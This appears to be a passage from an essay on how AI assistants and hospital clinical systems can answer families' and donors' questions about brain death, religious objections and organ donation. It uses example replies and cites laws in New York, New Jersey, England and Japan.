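> I'm so sorry about your brother. If the doctors have finished the tests and found that he is brain dead, he will not wake up or breathe for himself again. His heart is still beating because of the ventilator. This is not a coma. New York law counts brain death as death. If he had a religious objection to this, or the person making decisions for him does, the hospital must make a reasonable accommodation. That often means keeping the ventilator on for longer, but the hospital can set a limit. Some Orthodox rabbis would say he has died because he can never breathe on his own again, while others would say he is alive as long as his heart beats. I suggest calling his rabbi now and telling the doctor in charge about any objection today. You could also ask the doctor whether they have certified his death, how long they will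 keep the ventilator on, and whether you can see the hospital's written policy.

This reply is clear about the facts of recovery even though the rabbis disagree, and it takes no position on which of them is right. It leaves out organ donation, philosophers' views and other countries' laws because he did not ask about them and has enough to take in.

In New Jersey, the second paragraph would have to change: "Doctors here are not allowed to declare him dead from brain tests if they have reason to believe this would violate his own religious beliefs. What did he believe about when a person dies? If he believed that life lasts until the heart stops, the doctors need to know now, before they finish the tests." The assistant should ask what the brother believed without suggesting the answer that would trigger the exemption. If the doctors have already declared death without knowing his beliefs,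 the family should tell them immediately and may need a lawyer.

The person who asked about consent without giving a location could get this reply:

> I'm sorry you're facing this. Where is your relative being treated? If it's in the US, which state? And have the doctors declared death, or are they still doing tests? In many places, a hospital can stop the ventilator without the family's consent once doctors have declared death, though it may have to give you some time first. In a few places, it has to wait if your relative had religious objections. If your relative is still legally alive, different rules apply. If this could happen today, it's best to speak to the doctor in charge before you reply here. You can ask when they plan to stop the ventilator and whether they will wait while you get advice. You can also tell them about any beliefs your relative had about death, and ask for the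 hospital's ethics or patient relations team.

The questions come first because the answer depends on the person's responses, but the rest of the reply is useful even if the person never writes back. A reply with only a question about location would be accurate but could delay the family by an hour.

### The future donor's question

A woman who asks, "If I register as a donor, will I really be dead?" needs a different kind of answer, because she is healthy and has time to read it. *How Do You Know I Am Really Dead?*, from CIHR, Canada's federal funder of health research, describes this question as a key reason many Canadians hesitate to register.

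An assistant can begin with the dead donor rule. It should then explain that in donation after brain death, the donor's heart is still beating when surgery begins, while in donation after circulatory death, it has already been stopped for a set number of minutes.

The five-minute wait is based on a study, described by CIHR, in which Sonny Dhanani and colleagues observed 631 dying patients in 20 intensive care units across three countries. The heart restarted by itself in 14 per cent of cases, usually for only one or two beats. It never restarted after five minutes, and none of the patients survived.

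CIHR concludes that the heart will not restart after five minutes. That is slightly too strong, because when something happens to none of 631 people, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 200. "Researchers have not seen a heart restart after five minutes" would be accurate and still reassuring.

CIHR also quotes Dhanani's remark that "when you are brain dead, you stay brain dead". This addresses the fear of waking up on the operating table, but not the belief that a person with a beating heart is alive. The assistant should tell the woman that some religious authorities and philosophers hold that belief. If she shares it, she may want to find out whether she can limit her consent to donation after circulatory death, as people can on Japan's donor card, and whether local surgeons restart blood flow after death is declared.

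Even the effect of not registering as an organ donor depends on location. In England, as Tan, Cruse and colleagues explain, the law assumes that people who have not opted out would want to donate, unless their family objects. A woman there who doesn't register because she is unsure has therefore not ruled out donation. She should record her decision and tell her family.

### A clinical system

A hospital can configure its clinical system in advance to follow local law and the hospital's own policy. The system should then give the London doctor the current British form and a link to the code of practice it is based on, with the date each took effect.

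A general search might return Merck Manuals' *Guidelines for Determining Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria*, a checklist that looks suitable for any hospital. Only a footnote shows that it follows the 2023 American guideline, so a doctor in England could use it and wrongly stop after one examination.

Even "London" can be ambiguous, because London Health Sciences Centre, one of the institutions behind the Canadian survey, is in Ontario. A system configured for a specific hospital will not confuse that London with the one in England, but a general assistant might give a doctor the wrong country's checklist unless it confirms which country the doctor is in.

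Every answer about testing should show its source, its date and who approved it for that hospital. If a hospital's policy differs from state law, as it may in the United States for patients whose brains still release hormones, the system should show both and flag the conflict for a person to resolve.

A clinical system must not declare death. It can point out that nobody has recorded the patient's temperature, that a sedative may still be active, or that carbon dioxide did not rise far enough during the apnea test. If the record contains all the required results, the system should report this and leave the declaration to the doctors whom the law authorises. It should not change a patient's status to "deceased" by itself, because that could cancel a prescription or send a message to relatives before a doctor has confirmed the diagnosis. In New Jersey, the system should also remind the doctor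 to consider the patient's religious beliefs before declaring death.

Hospitals can also use these systems to prepare families. The Neurocritical Care Society recommends starting to talk with families before the examination, while doctors are waiting for sedatives to clear or making sure the injury is permanent. A hospital might wait for a relative to arrive, or avoid testing on a religious holiday. Staff should offer to let relatives watch the whole examination, including the apnea test. A clinical system could draft a leaflet for a doctor to check, explaining all this in the family's language and according to the law where the hospital is. Many of the Canadians surveyed wanted written information like this.

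### A consumer assistant

A consumer assistant has to find out where the patient is. Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask for the location if the user hasn't given it, or state which place their answer covers. They advise against guessing the location from the user's language. With a distressed user, the assistant should ask only questions that would change the answer. These are usually where the patient is and whether doctors have declared death, and sometimes what the patient believed.

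Medical AI should generally not bring up organ donation unless the user does. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Alliance Catastrophic Brain Injury Communication Tool v1* (2020) tells hospital staff not to mention donation before doctors have determined brain death, because doing so can damage trust and families need time to absorb the diagnosis. If relatives raise it, staff should say that they are committed to the patient and bring in a specialist. A chatbot that mentioned donation to someone who had only asked about a ventilator could damage trust in the same way.

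Japan is an exception because its law ties brain death to organ donation. An assistant must explain this link when it tells someone whether a patient there is legally dead, and it should add that the family is free to decline.

Families may need to hear the same explanation several times. *A Person-Centred Approach to Organ Donation Decision-Making After Brain Death* (Kitsiou and Tsiokanou, 2026) describes the wife and son of a 57-year-old man in Greece who thought death meant the heart had stopped. Staff explained brain death at length and then raised donation. His wife asked for time and worried about the Greek Orthodox Church's position, so staff described it and encouraged her to speak to her spiritual adviser. The next day the family asked again about the beating heart and the possibility of a miracle. They spent about an hour at his bedside, then agreed to donate, and staff offered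 to bring in a priest.

The hospital team in effect kept the four statements separate, telling the family what they had found, that he was legally dead, what the Church taught and whom to ask. But this is one case that ended calmly, and not everything in it is a good model. Staff raised donation in the first meeting, when the family had only begun to understand the diagnosis. They also said they would withdraw the ventilator unless the family chose donation or needed a short time to say goodbye. This may have been accurate, because Greek law provides for disconnecting the ventilator after brain death, according to *Maternal Corporeal Support in Terminal Stage Brain Astrocytoma*. However, some families would feel pressured to donate.

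An assistant can repeat an explanation at any hour, as often as a family needs, more easily than busy staff can. Because it cannot sit with the family or see when they have stopped listening, it should encourage them to return to the staff with a short list of questions.

### False hope and transfers

Telling a grieving man that some rabbis consider his brother alive could give him false hope. An assistant can reduce this risk by first explaining that his brother will not wake up, even if those rabbis are right.

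Some readers will still misunderstand the reply, but developers can measure how many. They could show people different versions, then give them the five-question test that Ludka and colleagues used. A version that left more people expecting recovery would need rewriting, however respectful it was.

A second worry is that assistants will encourage families to move brain-dead patients to New Jersey. But this option is already public, and hospitals deal with transfer requests. According to the Neurocritical Care Society, a hospital's accommodation policy can include instructions for contacting another facility.

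The assistant should not suggest a transfer to someone who is only trying to understand the diagnosis. If the family says the patient's faith forbids stopping the ventilator, the assistant should mention a transfer early, along with the obstacles and the likely cost, and explain that it will not help the patient recover.

### Legal advice and outdated law

Developers may also fear that answers about the law amount to legal advice. An assistant can explain what a statute requires and where it applies without telling a family whether to sue. If the dispute is urgent, the assistant can suggest that the family ask the hospital to wait while they contact a lawyer. It should be most careful where courts disagree, as U.S. courts do about whether the apnea test requires consent.

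Caution is justified. Wang and Suresh cite reports of accountants correcting AI tax guidance that applied American rules to Canadians, and of chatbots causing people in British employment disputes to miss tribunal deadlines. But a vague answer can also cause a family to miss a deadline that may be a few hours away.

Official rules or guidance in Britain, India and the United States have all changed since the start of 2025, so a model's training data may be out of date. If an assistant can search, it should check the current text before answering. Otherwise, it should give the date of its information and name the office or hospital department that would have the latest version.

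A medical AI should look for the local statute or official guidance, because even good secondary sources make mistakes. *Death pluralism* groups Israel with New Jersey as a place where a religious objection can keep a brain-dead patient legally alive. Under Israel's 2008 law, the patient is legally dead and the objection only keeps the ventilator running, so an assistant that relied on the paper would get the date of death wrong.

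### Harm to organ donation

The last objection is that people will be less likely to donate organs if assistants tell them that experts and religious authorities disagree about death. Some evidence supports this concern. *Families' understanding of brain death* found that relatives who accepted the patient's death when they heard the diagnosis were more likely to donate than those who thought death came only when the heart stopped. However, relatives who could correctly define brain death were no more willing to donate than those who could not. Relatives' beliefs about death seemed to matter more than their understanding of the diagnosis, but a study of this kind cannot show that changing those beliefs would change their decisions.

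Tan, Cruse and colleagues offer some reassurance that frank descriptions of death do not put people off organ donation. Their participants read that a relative's heart was still beating after brain death, or that a machine would pump blood to the kidneys and liver after a cardiac arrest. In both cases 73 per cent were willing to donate. At the end, 78 per cent said they would definitely or probably donate their own organs, close to the national figure of 80 per cent, though one participant wrote that the survey had given them new information and that they needed to "think again". The study had no comparison group that read less, and nobody read about rabbis or philosophers who reject brain death, so it does not rule out some loss of donors.

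Hiding the disagreement also does harm. *A scoping review of the perceptions of death* describes a 2005 survey in which 20 per cent of Canadians believed that doctors might declare death too early to obtain organs. People who already suspect this are likely to become more suspicious if they discover that an assistant left out what their own rabbi or imam teaches. Some people will decline to donate after reading an honest answer, but a donor who believes that life lasts until the heart stops, and who agreed only because nobody explained that the heart would still be beating, has not made an informed choice.
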